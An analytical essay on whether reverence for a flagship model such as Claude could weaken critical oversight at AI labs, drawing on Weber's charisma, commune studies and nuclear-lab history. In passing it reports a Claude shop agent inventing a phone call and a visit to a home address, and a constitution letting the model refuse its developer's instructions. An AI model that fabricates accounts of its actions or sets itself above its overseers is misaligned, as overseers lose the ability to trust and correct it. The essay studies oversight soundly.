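# Can reverence for a flagship model weaken critical oversight inside an AI lab?

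## What does it mean to revere a model, and what is the worry?

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Each of these labs builds its products and much of its identity around a flagship model: Claude at Anthropic, GPT at OpenAI and Gemini at Google. Before a release, the lab's own staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that also describes its abilities and faults. Frontier labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks a lab tests for and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A lab can rewrite its own framework. According to *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, Anthropic promised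 in its 2023 version not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe, then dropped the hard promise in a later version.

Oversight therefore depends heavily on employees who judge their own product. Some observers fear that these employees have come to revere it. Reverence here means regard for a model beyond valuing its usefulness, whether awe, affection, deference to its judgement or a mixture of these. They worry that reverence will make employees slower to see a flaw, report it, or hold back a release because of it.

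### The exchange of May 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts on Twitter as roon wrote that Anthropic "loves and worships claude" and is run in significant part by Claude. *What is Anthropic?*, by the blogger thezvi, preserves the post and the replies. roon compared Anthropic to a monastery, allowed that the same was partly true of OpenAI, and guessed that Claude would soon have a hand in hiring and performance reviews. In roon's view, GPT mostly does not inspire worship, because OpenAI shaped it as a tool and people use it as they would a well-made car. roon professed to be "somewhat in awe" of the social force Claude had become, but also called the post a caution and warned of a "single point of failure". If a whole organisation takes its moral bearings from one model, nobody there is independent enough of the model to catch its mistakes.

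Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, denied that the things roon cited were evidence of worship. She attributed them to "higher concern about AI traits generalizing in humanlike ways". Her technical point is that traits a model learns in training carry over to situations the training never covered, and may do so much as they would in a person. A model that has learned to see itself as a mere tool could therefore pick up other, unwanted traits too.

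Another Anthropic employee, who posts as jeremy, replied that they grew up in a "culty environment", are good at spotting cultishness, and almost never see it at work. jeremy conceded that staff study Claude closely and with some affection, but said "monasteries don't staff a department to catch god lying". jeremy added that monasteries don't red-team their messiah either, meaning they don't deliberately attack it to find its faults.

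The line carries real evidence, since Anthropic does pay people to look for deception in Claude, but it settles less than it seems to. For centuries the Catholic Church employed an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood, so an institution can be reverent and still organise doubt. The existence of a testing department also shows only that somebody is looking, not that managers act on what the department finds.

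Two people from outside both companies partly sided with roon. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, called the post "fairly accurate" and found the way Anthropic relates to Claude "pretty scary". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that it felt real and called it "directionally helpful", though he said the description could be better. Their view deserves some extra weight because roon works for a competitor, and Askell and jeremy work for Anthropic. The pseudonymous model-watcher janus made the opposite complaint: "Anthropic does not love and worship Claude enough." According to janus, Claude once had something more overtly god-shaped in it, and Anthropic failed to notice because it wasn't paying enough attention. janus also wanted reverence "balanced by irreverence".

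roon then gave some ground. To Askell, roon admitted to "quite a low bar" for what counts as worship, and to jeremy, some poetic flourish, though roon still held that Anthropic was setting Claude up as "an ultimate arbiter of good". How low the bar sits matters a great deal here. thezvi remarks that roon finds it obvious that parents worship their children in this sense. Parents of that sort still take a child to the doctor, and some of them are the first to see that the child is ill. So one can grant roon the word and have learned nothing yet about oversight. Nobody in the exchange pointed to a flaw that went unreported, or to a release that went ahead, because somebody at Anthropic loved Claude.

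### The practices people point to

The critics can point to a set of unusual practices, all of them public. Each has an innocent interpretation as well as a worrying one.

The name "Claude" is partly a tribute to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and partly just a friendly name, according to *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker report from inside Anthropic's offices. Staff at other technology firms gossip about the executives, but at Anthropic "everyone gossips about Claude". Joshua Batson, a researcher there, says "please" and "thank you" to it at home, though less often during working hours. The harmless explanation is that a likeable character sells, and that people are polite to anything that talks. The worry is that a named character draws the kind of loyalty people feel towards a colleague, which would make its faults harder to report than an ordinary software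 bug.

Yet the same staff are happy to trick the model. When Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in the lunchroom, employees asked it for meth and broadswords and invented discount codes, one of which got a worker 100% off. A surge in orders for tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% in a day. This behaviour doesn't look much like reverence, and it exposed faults in the model, which also invented a phone call and claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address.

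Anthropic's constitution has drawn the most comment. In more than 20,000 words, written mainly for Claude to learn from in training, it sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. It allows Claude to refuse instructions it judges unethical, even Anthropic's own. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor who has since joined Anthropic, quotes the constitution's closing hope that Claude will find in it "a self worth being" and comments, "That's how you talk about a child." Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI found the permission to refuse "actually a bit terrifying". A company that trains a model to object on moral grounds might, over time, begin to treat the model's objections as binding.

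The text of Anthropic's constitution points away from deference to Claude. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on how Claude should be and behave, which gives it authority over Claude's training and instructions but gives Claude none over the staff. The constitution also tells Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its own ethics, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. That is close to the opposite of deference. Anthropic says it explains the values at such length because a model that understands the reasons for a rule will handle unforeseen cases better. Rozenshtein adds two more practical motives: customers like Claude's manner, and a company that taught its model careful judgement can defend itself better in court. It is harder to interpret Anthropic's decision to ask earlier versions of Claude for comments on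 the draft, which could be ordinary user testing or the start of something else.

Anthropic also studies whether Claude has a welfare to protect. The company says it does not know whether the model is conscious, and a researcher on the subject has put the chance at about 15%. It has consulted priests and rabbis on the question, as well as an outside psychiatrist who spent 20 hours in conversation with Claude and found a relatively healthy neurotic personality. These details come from 虎嗅网's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026), which concludes that nobody resembles believers more than Anthropic's own staff. Their conduct could equally be called prudence, since it would be odd to ignore a 15% chance that a product could suffer, and 20 hours of close questioning could also uncover problems with the model. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, discusses the "bliss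 attractor", a tendency of Claude models to drift into rapturous spiritual talk when left to converse with each other. Someone who worshipped the model might have taken this for revelation, but when asked why it had become more common between two versions, Fish said the team had "a lot of uncertainty".

In October 2026 the company went further and banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. The rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The testing exemption is the one that matters for safety. If Anthropic had banned harsh tests out of concern for Claude's feelings, that would have been direct evidence that regard for a model was getting in the way of finding its faults.

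Another example is Anthropic's care for its retired models. The company has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists, and to interview each model when it retires. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the whole process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites users' attachment, researchers' needs, safety, and the possible welfare of the models as reasons. Storing an old model costs little and allows people to examine it again. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* is more skeptical of what followed. Opus 3 stayed available to paying customers and got a weekly newsletter for its essays. The worry is that a company that finds it this hard to let go of a harmless old model might also find it hard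 to withdraw a faulty new one.

Some stories about people revering AI models deserve no weight. *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats a rumour that a Spectator columnist had qualified with "if true". The article also mentions that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commissioned wooden effigies, but these represented "unaligned" AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, so the story is about fear more than devotion.

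### Four kinds of reverence, four steps of oversight

"Worship" covers several attitudes, and a person can have one without the others. Awe at ability is the sense that a model can do extraordinary things. Affection is fondness for it as a character. Moral deference means trusting its judgement of right and wrong above one's own, and is the closest of these attitudes to what the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority. Identification with one's own creation means that makers feel the model is part of themselves and take its successes and failures personally.

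Oversight can also be broken into steps. Somebody has to notice the flaw and report it, those with power have to take the report seriously, and someone must then be able and willing to delay or halt the release. A failure at any step is enough to let a dangerous model out, and the four attitudes affect these steps differently.

Awe can make testers miss problems, because someone who expects brilliance may read a strange answer as depth. It can also make a flaw look too small to report beside everything the model does well, and make managers impatient with whoever reports it, since a delay seems worse when the model is more promising. But a tester who believes a model is very able will also look harder for abilities it might be hiding, and will take a small lapse more seriously. 赵 reports in *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它* that in 2019 the safety team at OpenAI, then led by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's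 chief executive, held up talks on a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft for several months. The team did so because it overestimated GPT-3, thinking it might turn out to be AGI, a machine with general abilities on a human level.

People who feel affection for a model spend more time with it. Someone who chats with Claude every evening will know its habits better than someone who only runs a test suite, and should notice a change sooner, but may also make excuses for the model. Reporting a problem can feel like informing on a friend or like getting a friend help, and a manager who is fond of the model may take the complaint as unkind or as a reason to fix the problem. Affection should make it painful to withdraw a model already in use, but it gives no obvious reason to rush the release of an unfinished one. Someone who cares about the model might ask for more time.

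Moral deference causes trouble earlier, because it changes what staff count as a flaw. If a tester disagrees with the model about a hard case and concludes that the model must be right, the tester sees no flaw to report. If a colleague raises the case anyway, a deferential manager may ask the model and give its answer more weight than the colleague's. A decision to stop the model would then depend on the model's consent. Deference could also be a real protection, since a model with good values might object to a reckless plan and staff who respected its judgement would listen. But this works only if the model's values are good, and oversight is meant to find out whether they are. This is the kind of reverence roon meant by the "arbiter of good", and the kind jeremy most flatly denied.

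Identification is the most familiar of the four and is much like an engineer's pride. Makers know where they cut corners, but they also tend to test for the failures they have already thought of and to take a bug report as a judgment of themselves. A senior person whose reputation rests on the model has reason to dismiss a report, but equal reason to delay the release until the model is good enough. A reader of thezvi's post argued for pride as a cure, citing the passage in Isaiah where a carpenter bows down to an idol he has just carved. To worship it, he has to forget that he made it. A builder who remembers every compromise in the training run is unlikely to treat the model as an oracle, so identification may protect against moral deference even though it makes criticism harder to take.

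### What else keeps people quiet

If staff at a lab stay silent about a flaw, reverence is only one possible reason, and at least four others are more familiar.

Equity comes to mind first. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and employees who hold shares could lose money if a flagship release slips. According to Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, Amodei was concerned that new hires had not come for the mission.

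Fear of retaliation is another worry. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, and former employees would speak only anonymously, to avoid reprisals, according to excerpts quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). In *Notes on Anthropic*, Manthorpe had a different impression, that people could say bad things without fear of retribution. After an interview, an Anthropic researcher mentioned that a former professor expected AI to improve the quality of advice. When Manthorpe asked why he had not said so on the record, he replied, "That's not the Anthropic way." Both reports may be accurate, since gloom about AI in general is welcome at Anthropic, even expected, and carries no risk for an employee, but criticizing the company or Claude is a different act.

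Competition can defeat oversight even when nobody is silenced. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Coxon was plainly in awe of the technology, expecting "superhuman systems that can hack anything", but he still objected to an audience of 100 million. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

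Loyalty to founders is the explanation most easily mistaken for reverence towards a model, because people describe both in religious terms. One of Anthropic's main investors has said in private that Amodei is more like a religious leader than a chief executive, 赵 reports. Staff call his fortnightly talks "Dario Vision Quests", and an Anthropic hiring manager described the company's culture interview as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", in a text message quoted by Slashdot. The Post found a belief at the core of the culture that Anthropic and Amodei "know what's best for the world". The founders also hold formal power, with 50.1% of the votes locked into a single share, as 虎嗅网 reports. All of this concerns Amodei, his co-founders and the company's mission, so an employee could believe it all and still think Claude is mediocre software.

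The explanations predict different things, so it may be possible to tell them apart. If money is the cause, people with larger shareholdings should stay quieter, and to about the same degree whichever model is at issue. If fear is the cause, people should talk anonymously or after they leave. Under competitive pressure, staff find the flaw and report it but the release goes ahead anyway, so oversight fails only at the last step. Loyalty to founders would leave people free to mock Claude but reluctant to question Amodei's decisions. Reverence for the model should affect an earlier step, with those closest to the model missing or excusing faults that less attached colleagues can see, even where speaking up is safe and nobody's shares depend on it.

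## Can a machine hold charismatic authority?

roon's comparison of Anthropic to a monastery rests on an old idea in sociology, that people sometimes obey because they believe someone has extraordinary powers. Max Weber gave the idea its standard form. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English title for the first part of his *Economy and Society*, asked why people accept orders at all. Habit, affection and self-interest explain some obedience, but in his view no system of rule relies on these alone. Rulers also try to make people believe that they have a right to command.

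He distinguished three grounds for that belief. Under legal authority, people obey rules, and they obey an official only as far as the rules allow. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief or king whose position is sacred by custom. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's holiness, heroism or exemplary character. Weber meant these as pure types and expected real organisations to mix them. An AI lab's contracts, job titles and safety framework all belong to legal authority, so the question is whether a model could also hold some charismatic authority.

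### Weber's theory

Weber defined charisma by how followers treat a leader, although the word now suggests personal magnetism. In his sense, a charismatic leader is someone whom others treat as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers, whether or not the powers are real. His examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a very sophisticated swindler. By this definition, whether Claude has charisma at Anthropic depends on how people there treat it, not on how wise it is.

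Followers give this recognition freely, but they also feel it as a duty and look down on anyone who withholds it. This matters for critical oversight because followers come to see a doubter as disloyal rather than possibly mistaken.

The leader also has to keep proving their charisma. If they go too long without success, and above all if their followers stop benefiting, their authority will probably disappear. Weber mentions the emperors of China, who had to do public penance after floods and droughts and might even have to abdicate. Charismatic authority is therefore more fragile than the authority of an official such as a tax inspector, which survives a bad year.

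In the pure form of charismatic authority, the leader has disciples instead of officials. The disciples have no salaries, careers or fixed areas of responsibility, and the leader decides each case afresh, without a rulebook. An organisation run entirely this way could not have an independent testing department, because nobody in it would hold an office with the power to say no.

Such an arrangement can't last, because disciples want families and a secure income, and the leader eventually dies. Charisma then turns into tradition or rules, a process called routinisation. According to Weber, a group can find a successor by searching for someone with the right signs, consulting an oracle, accepting the leader's own nominee, letting the disciples choose, following the bloodline, or passing charisma on by ritual. Ritual has the oddest result, because it attaches charisma to an office rather than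 an individual, as when ordination makes a man a priest whatever his character.

Weber's account of charismatic authority concerns people, with one exception. He likens the search for a new Dalai Lama to the choice of a new Apis bull, a sacred animal in ancient Egypt. He makes the comparison in passing, and priests had to interpret the bull, but he evidently didn't think it absurd that a non-human could hold charisma.

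Later writers have broadened the concept. Barisione, in *Reviving meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, argues that much of *Economy and Society* already places charisma in institutions, roles and rituals of investiture. On this reading, charisma appears when a social position meets a public expectation at the right moment, as when a drought makes people look to the magician. The American sociologist Edward Shils had gone further in *Charisma, Order, and Status* (1965) and other essays of the 1960s, arguing that people find charisma in whatever seems close to the powers that give the world its order. On his account, institutions, symbols and even physical objects can have it, usually in a weak form. A language model easily meets Shils's definition, but so do a supreme court and a national flag, and a concept this broad can't by itself explain why testers at a particular lab would go quiet.

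### The laptop

*Charismatic Technology*, by Morgan Ames, who studies the social side of computing, gives the fullest account of devotion to a machine. It applies Weber's concept to the XO, a laptop made by One Laptop per Child. The project came out of the MIT Media Lab and set out in 2005 to transform education in poorer countries by giving children computers. Ames argues that an object's charisma lies in what it promises to do. Nicholas Negroponte, the project's public face, said the XO could help end poverty and create peace, and called it "probably the only hope" of doing so.

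The laptop fell well short of its promise. Admirers loved the hand crank for charging it, but no working prototype ever had one. A special key was supposed to let children see the code behind any program, but it often didn't work, and in months of observation Ames never saw anyone use it. The laptops could connect to each other without the internet, but they slowed to a stop when more than a few tried. The "hundred-dollar laptop" never cost less than $188, and the project sold about 2.5 million after hoping to sell hundreds of millions.

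The believers overlooked some facts about themselves. Developers liked to say they had taught themselves to program as children, and they assumed other children would do the same. When Ames asked further, she found that all of them had had help, such as a stable home, middle-class money and often a father who was a programmer or an engineer. Seymour Papert, whose theory of learning lay behind the project, wrote about the few children who took to computers and left out the rest. Once the laptops arrived, almost none of the children cared about the project's vision or its learning software, as Ames told Jenkins (2019) in *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'*. The people who built the machine failed to notice this, without anyone having to suppress a report, because they were looking at children who resembled them.

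Failure did little to discourage supporters. Journalists kept mentioning the crank, and supporters kept repeating stories, probably apocryphal, of children who taught their parents to read. Ames compares this to a century of earlier classroom technologies, from film to television. When those disappointed, their promoters often blamed schools and teachers for problems that teachers could not solve.

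Ames treats the laptop's lasting appeal despite failure as the evidence of its charisma. That is a reasonable way to find cases, but it can't show that charisma survives failure, because a machine whose admirers had given up on it would not have been included in the study.

### Oppenheimer's followers

Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States built the atomic bomb, is an example of charisma in a technical organisation full of sceptics. In *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, Thorpe and Shapin (2000) collected participants' memories of Oppenheimer, its scientific director. Many called him a natural leader, yet hardly anyone had expected him to be one. A friend had said he couldn't run a hamburger stand, and when two colleagues pressed him to decide who was in charge of what, he swore at them.

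Oppenheimer also wanted to join the army. He had taken his enlistment physical and agreed that the senior scientists would become officers. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher told him that making the scientists officers would ruin the laboratory, partly because they would no longer be free to criticise their superiors in rank, and threatened to stay away. Bacher's letter of acceptance included his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. Oppenheimer gave in and became the scientists' champion against the generals. Thorpe and Shapin therefore call his charisma an "interactional accomplishment", something he and his followers produced together. It met a need, since nobody was sure whether Los Alamos was an army base, a university or a factory, and someone everyone trusted could settle questions that the rules left open.

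Oppenheimer's charisma seems to have helped criticism. When a security officer complained that a young soldier had sat on his desk, Oppenheimer replied that anybody in the laboratory could sit on anybody else's desk. He also defended a weekly meeting where scientific staff heard about work outside their specialties, against the military's policy that each man should know only his own part. This openness helped them build the bomb, but the freedom to say that a design won't work is much narrower than the freedom to stop the project.

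Oppenheimer's followers were also generous in giving him credit. Colleagues later attributed the weekly meetings to him, though Hans Bethe had proposed them. When deadlines tightened near the end of the war, the Cowpuncher Committee drove the schedule, and scientists tended to associate the pressure with Oppenheimer's deputies. A flagship model could benefit in the same way if staff credit it with successes and blame failures on whoever wrote the instructions.

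The evidence has a large gap. Every use of the word "charisma" that Thorpe and Shapin found dates from after the bomb had worked, and security rules had forbidden staff to keep journals. The bomb's success may have led staff to remember Oppenheimer, their director, more favorably. Not everyone was in awe of him, either. The physicist Emilio Segrè found his displays of learning slightly ridiculous but still went to work for him at Los Alamos.

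### Tests that build belief

In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson went to Livermore, the other American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It*, he recounts that Livermore's main product was tests, since factories elsewhere made the weapons. A test checked a design, but it also trained young staff and determined people's place in the hierarchy, so that "people were tested as much as weapons". In *Nuclear Rites*, a review of Gusterson's book of the same name, Yee (1998) notes that even the security clearance was a rite of passage.

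Each successful test made people more confident. According to a review in MIT Technology Review, overcoming the technical obstacles strengthened the scientists' belief that competent people could control these weapons, and this confidence extended to the political and military settings where someone might use them. A test in the Nevada desert provides no evidence about control in those settings. The book's publisher, University of California Press, says the scientists came to identify "in an almost romantic way" with the power of machines they did not fear.

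Livermore's managers insisted throughout the 1980s that nobody could be sure of ageing weapons without testing them. The government suspended testing in 1992, and within a decade the laboratory had built a consensus among staff that tests weren't necessary. Designers told Gusterson that they had great confidence in the weapons because experiments and computer models converged and because designers agreed with one another. Livermore had also received the most powerful laser in the world and a share of a programme that began at $4.5 billion a year, so staff had both new evidence and a financial reason to find it convincing. The change in opinion therefore doesn't show that their confidence had never depended on the tests.

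Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, was the only person in the laboratory to say publicly that it could do without tests. When his colleagues came to agree, he criticised the programme that replaced the tests. Long work on the weapons had evidently not dulled his judgement.

AI labs have a version of this rite. Before each release, staff spend weeks trying to make the model misbehave, and if the release then goes well, they may feel that they know how to handle such models. A lab could grow overconfident this way even if no one revered the model, because the staff believe in their own mastery. The comparison is weaker on fear, since people at AI labs constantly talk about the technology's dangers.

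### How well does a language model fit?

A flagship model easily meets the test of extraordinary ability. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, note that people who talk about these systems drift towards theological words such as "omniscience". Oppenheimer's colleagues spoke of him in much the same way. Bethe said that Oppenheimer understood everything in the laboratory and could keep it all in his head. A model with access to all of a lab's code and documents could come closer to that than any physicist.

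The model also passes the test of repeated proof. But while disciples retell a prophet's few miracles, engineers who use Claude all day see many small successes and many blunders, and they log both. Seeing both constantly may lead them to respect Claude as a good tool more often than to become devoted to it.

Unlike the laptop or the Apis bull, a model can also reply in words. It can give reasons, apologise and argue. That must make it easier to treat as a person, but people can do so without finding it charismatic. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews research showing that people are polite to computers even when they know they are dealing with one, so Joshua Batson's "please" and "thank you" to Claude are unremarkable. In one experiment it describes, people played a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. They cooperated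 more with bots than with human partners, but the difference disappeared when they learned they were playing a bot, and lab staff always know they are dealing with a model.

The fit is much worse for obedience. Weber deliberately excluded influence that comes from being good at something from his definition of authority, and gave skill in discussion as an example. Authority exists only where people carry out an order because it is an order, whatever they think of its content. An engineer who is persuaded by Claude's argument is not obeying anyone, but she is close to obeying if she drops an objection because Claude disagreed and still can't see where she went wrong. So of the four kinds of reverence, only moral deference can amount to charismatic authority in Weber's sense.

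Yasseri and colleagues point out that a machine's outputs can also gain authority through delegation and organisational rules. If a manager requires Claude's approval before code is merged, an engineer who waits for that approval is obeying the manager. An outsider would see the same behaviour if the engineer waited out of reverence for Claude.

The limited public evidence mostly suggests that recognition is not a duty at Anthropic. Staff have cheated Claude's lunchroom shop out of its tungsten cubes, which doesn't look like the behavior of people obliged to revere it. Pollak and colleagues suggest that people may cede authority to an AI system more easily if their workplace treats its personhood as a serious question, and that a company's tone on the subject may therefore matter for its own employees. This would apply to Anthropic more than to most companies, but it is a hypothesis, and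 they offer no data from inside a lab.

Claude differs most obviously from Weber's charismatic leader in how much power others have over it. Anthropic's staff can test, retrain and replace Claude, whereas Weber wrote that no prophet has ever thought his gift depended on what the masses made of him. But Rabi and Bacher changed Oppenheimer in a somewhat similar way, and it gave him more authority. This suggests that people can reshape a leader and still be his disciples, even if that seems absurd.

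Weber also noticed that disciples who choose a new leader don't feel free to choose. They believe there is a right answer and that they would have to atone for getting it wrong. The test for a lab is whether the people who train the model think they are designing a product or discovering who it really is. When janus complained that Anthropic had overlooked something god-shaped in an earlier Claude, janus was speaking as a disciple. If trainers came to feel the same way, they would still have the power to change the model but might hesitate to use it.

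Routinisation may matter most in practice. A particular version of Claude lasts a year or two, but the name carries on, and each new version inherits the regard that earlier ones earned. This resembles the charisma of office, and the danger is that people trust a new model because of its name before anyone knows how it behaves. Christians fought over a similar question in the fourth century, when the Donatists of North Africa refused to accept sacraments from unworthy priests. A safety team should likewise judge every version on its own behaviour, with no trust carried over from earlier ones. Safety frameworks and system cards require roughly this, provided that staff treat them as real tests. If the system card became a formality before launch, it would give the new model authority without testing it.

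### When the model fails in public

On Weber's account, public failures should erode belief only if they continue and followers suffer from them. Ames would instead expect believers to explain a failure and carry on.

Both could be right about different people. Customers lose little by switching models, so they should behave as Weber describes. Staff have more at stake. Weber thought that a leader's inner circle has stronger reasons than ordinary followers to keep the group going, because their ideals and livelihoods depend on it. So a lab's employees should go on excusing a model after its users have stopped. But employees who own shares would do the same even if they didn't revere the model.

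Unlike a prophet's followers, believers in a language model can also give up on one version and keep their faith in the model line, saying that the next model won't have the old one's problem. Sometimes they are right, because retraining does fix faults. But an excuse can sound the same as a diagnosis until someone checks it. An engineer who blames a strange answer on a badly built test should be willing to rebuild the test, run it again, and count the result against the model if the strange answer comes back.

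### The founder, the idea or the model?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the reverence is for a person rather than the machine. Perhaps Anthropic's staff revere Dario Amodei, and some of that reverence carries over to Claude. The laptop's history gives this some support. According to Ames, Negroponte and Papert were both charismatic and used their charisma to promote the machine. Ames told Jenkins that Negroponte often called the whole project "the life's work of Seymour Papert".

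People may instead revere the idea of superhuman AI, and would feel the same about any machine that seemed to be getting there. Ames describes Americans making the same utopian promises about the railway, then radio, then the internet, as their excitement moved to each newer technology. Jacob Coxon's awe of AI did not make him loyal to the model of either company he had worked for.

Some events would help distinguish these possibilities. If a rival's model clearly overtakes Claude, people in love with the idea should start to admire the rival instead, at least in private, while people attached to Claude should remain loyal and find reasons to justify it. If Amodei ordered a change to Claude's character and Claude objected, followers of Amodei would make the change with little hesitation. Hesitation would be evidence of Claude's authority only among staff who found its arguments unconvincing,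 because the others might just have been persuaded.

In a better test, researchers could show lab employees transcripts in which a model does something wrong, and ask how serious each fault is and whether it should delay a release. The transcripts would be identical except for the label, which would name the company's current flagship, an obscure in-house model, a retired favourite such as Claude Opus 3, or a rival's flagship. Loyalty to the founders or the company should make employees lenient towards all three in-house models. Awe of advanced AI in general should make them as lenient towards the rival's flagship as towards their own. Financial interest should make them lenient towards the current flagship, which brings in the revenue, but would give them little reason to protect a retired model. If employees excused faults in the retired favourite that they condemned in the obscure model,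 reverence for the model itself would be the most likely explanation.

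## How do high-commitment organisations shape dissent?

Some organisations work hard to keep alive the devotion that Weber expected to give way to rules and salaries. A high-commitment organisation keeps its members through shared belief and belonging more than through pay or rules. Monasteries and communes are the clearest examples, and some companies come close. For half a century, sociologists have studied how such groups win commitment, but they have measured its effect on dissent much less often, so some of what follows is inference.

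### Kanter's communes

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty communes founded in the United States before the Civil War. She counted the nine that lasted at least 25 years, about a generation, as successes and the other twenty-one as failures. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968) and a later book, *Commitment and Community*, she described six "commitment mechanisms" that the long-lived communes tended to use more than the others did.

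Two of Kanter's commitment mechanisms require a lot from members. Sacrifice means giving something up to belong, such as alcohol, meat or sex. Kanter reasoned that people who have given up a lot persuade themselves it was worth it. Investment means putting property, time and energy into the group that members can't recover if they leave.

Renunciation means giving up ties that compete with the group, including ties to a spouse or family inside it. Communion replaces those ties with shared work, rituals and regular meetings, until members think of themselves as "we".

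Mortification and transcendence change how members see themselves. Mortification strips away their old identity and pride, often through confession or criticism by other members. Transcendence offers something greater in their place, usually a doctrine that explains everything and leaders who seem to have access to higher wisdom. In 1968 Kanter called transcendence "surrender".

*Group Mechanisms and Group Cohesion* (Twaddle, 1982) gives some of Kanter's figures. Among the successful communes, 57% had special words for outsiders, and none of the failures did. Members spent more than two-thirds of the day with the group in 63% of the successful communes, compared with 23% of the failures. These differences are large, but the sample had only nine successful communes, so 57% must mean four out of seven, with no record for the other two.

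The long-lived communes all held regular meetings, and members had a say in everyday matters. But leaders generally kept decisions about values for themselves, and a circle of deputies handled routine business on their behalf. Members also criticised each other. At Oneida, in upstate New York, a member would listen while others described the faults in his or her character. So a commune could have plenty of frank talk and still give nobody a way to say that the whole plan was wrong. The equivalent at an AI lab would be staff who argue about how to run a test but never about whether to release the model.

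Kanter's comparison can't show that commitment silenced anyone, because she measured how long communes lasted. A commune that lasted twenty-five years under a disastrous leader would count as a success, while one whose members argued openly, saw that it wasn't working and left would count as a failure.

Scholars have also questioned whether Kanter's mechanisms produced the commitment. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reviews the objections. John Hall reanalysed Kanter's data and found that commitment was associated with a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers. Many of the longest-lived communes began as religious sects that had emigrated from Europe together, so their members may have been devoted before the mechanisms were applied. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined the demands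 that 83 communes made on their members. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the demands made no difference in secular communes. This makes it harder to apply Kanter's findings to a company, even one with a mission.

Rubin and colleagues then surveyed communities that still existed and got 215 usable responses, usually one per community. They measured success by how satisfied respondents were with the way their community made decisions, including whether it excluded some voices. Decision-making structure mattered more than any other factor. Measuring success this way partly guarantees that result, and a single respondent may not know who feels excluded. Still, the survey usefully corrects Kanter, whose measure of success ignored whether members felt heard.

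### Pressure from colleagues

A company can't physically isolate its staff, but it may still be able to win their undivided loyalty. Lewis Coser's *Greedy Institutions* (1974) describes organisations that do this by weakening a person's ties to everyone else. Rulers liked to give high office to eunuchs and foreigners, who had no family or local following and so depended entirely on the ruler's favour. Coser thought that celibacy and free love served the same purpose in communes, since both stop couples from putting each other first.

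His account suggests two ways commitment could weaken critical oversight. If people's friends, partner and income all come from one place, they risk losing all of them by making enemies there, so they are slower to report a flaw. They are also slower to notice a flaw, because they have nobody outside to tell them that something they have got used to is strange.

Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman applied similar ideas to ordinary firms in *Culture as Social Control* (1996). Managers can write rules only for situations they foresee and can reward only what they can measure. When the work is uncertain, they rely on shared norms, which colleagues enforce through approval and disapproval. O'Reilly and Chatman argue that strong-culture companies and cults use much the same psychological methods. Both draw people in through small voluntary steps and surround them with others who agree. But the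 same methods can support different norms, so a company could use them to make employees agreeable or to make employees ashamed of hiding an error.

For *Engineering Culture* (1992), Gideon Kunda studied a high-commitment culture through fieldwork in the engineering division of a large American technology company, which he called Tech. The engineers mocked the company's slogans and warned each other about burnout, but they kept working punishing hours. Because Tech prided itself on openness, a cynical remark at a workshop could be taken as proof that people there spoke freely. Joking gave the engineers some private distance from the company without changing what the company did.

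Kunda's findings weaken the case that Anthropic staff showed a lack of reverence for Claude by playing pranks on its lunchroom shop. The engineers Kunda studied at Tech were obedient even though their jokes made them look otherwise. The pranks do count for more than Tech's jokes in one respect, because they exposed faults that Anthropic then published.

James Barker found that colleagues can be stricter than bosses. In *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), he followed a small circuit-board manufacturer that had replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. The teams first agreed on values, such as taking responsibility for delivering on time. Over the next few years, they turned these into rules about attendance and conduct, and enforced them on each other. One worker told Barker that he could once chat when the boss was away, but now the whole team was watching him. He could not easily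 complain that management had imposed the rules, because he had helped write them.

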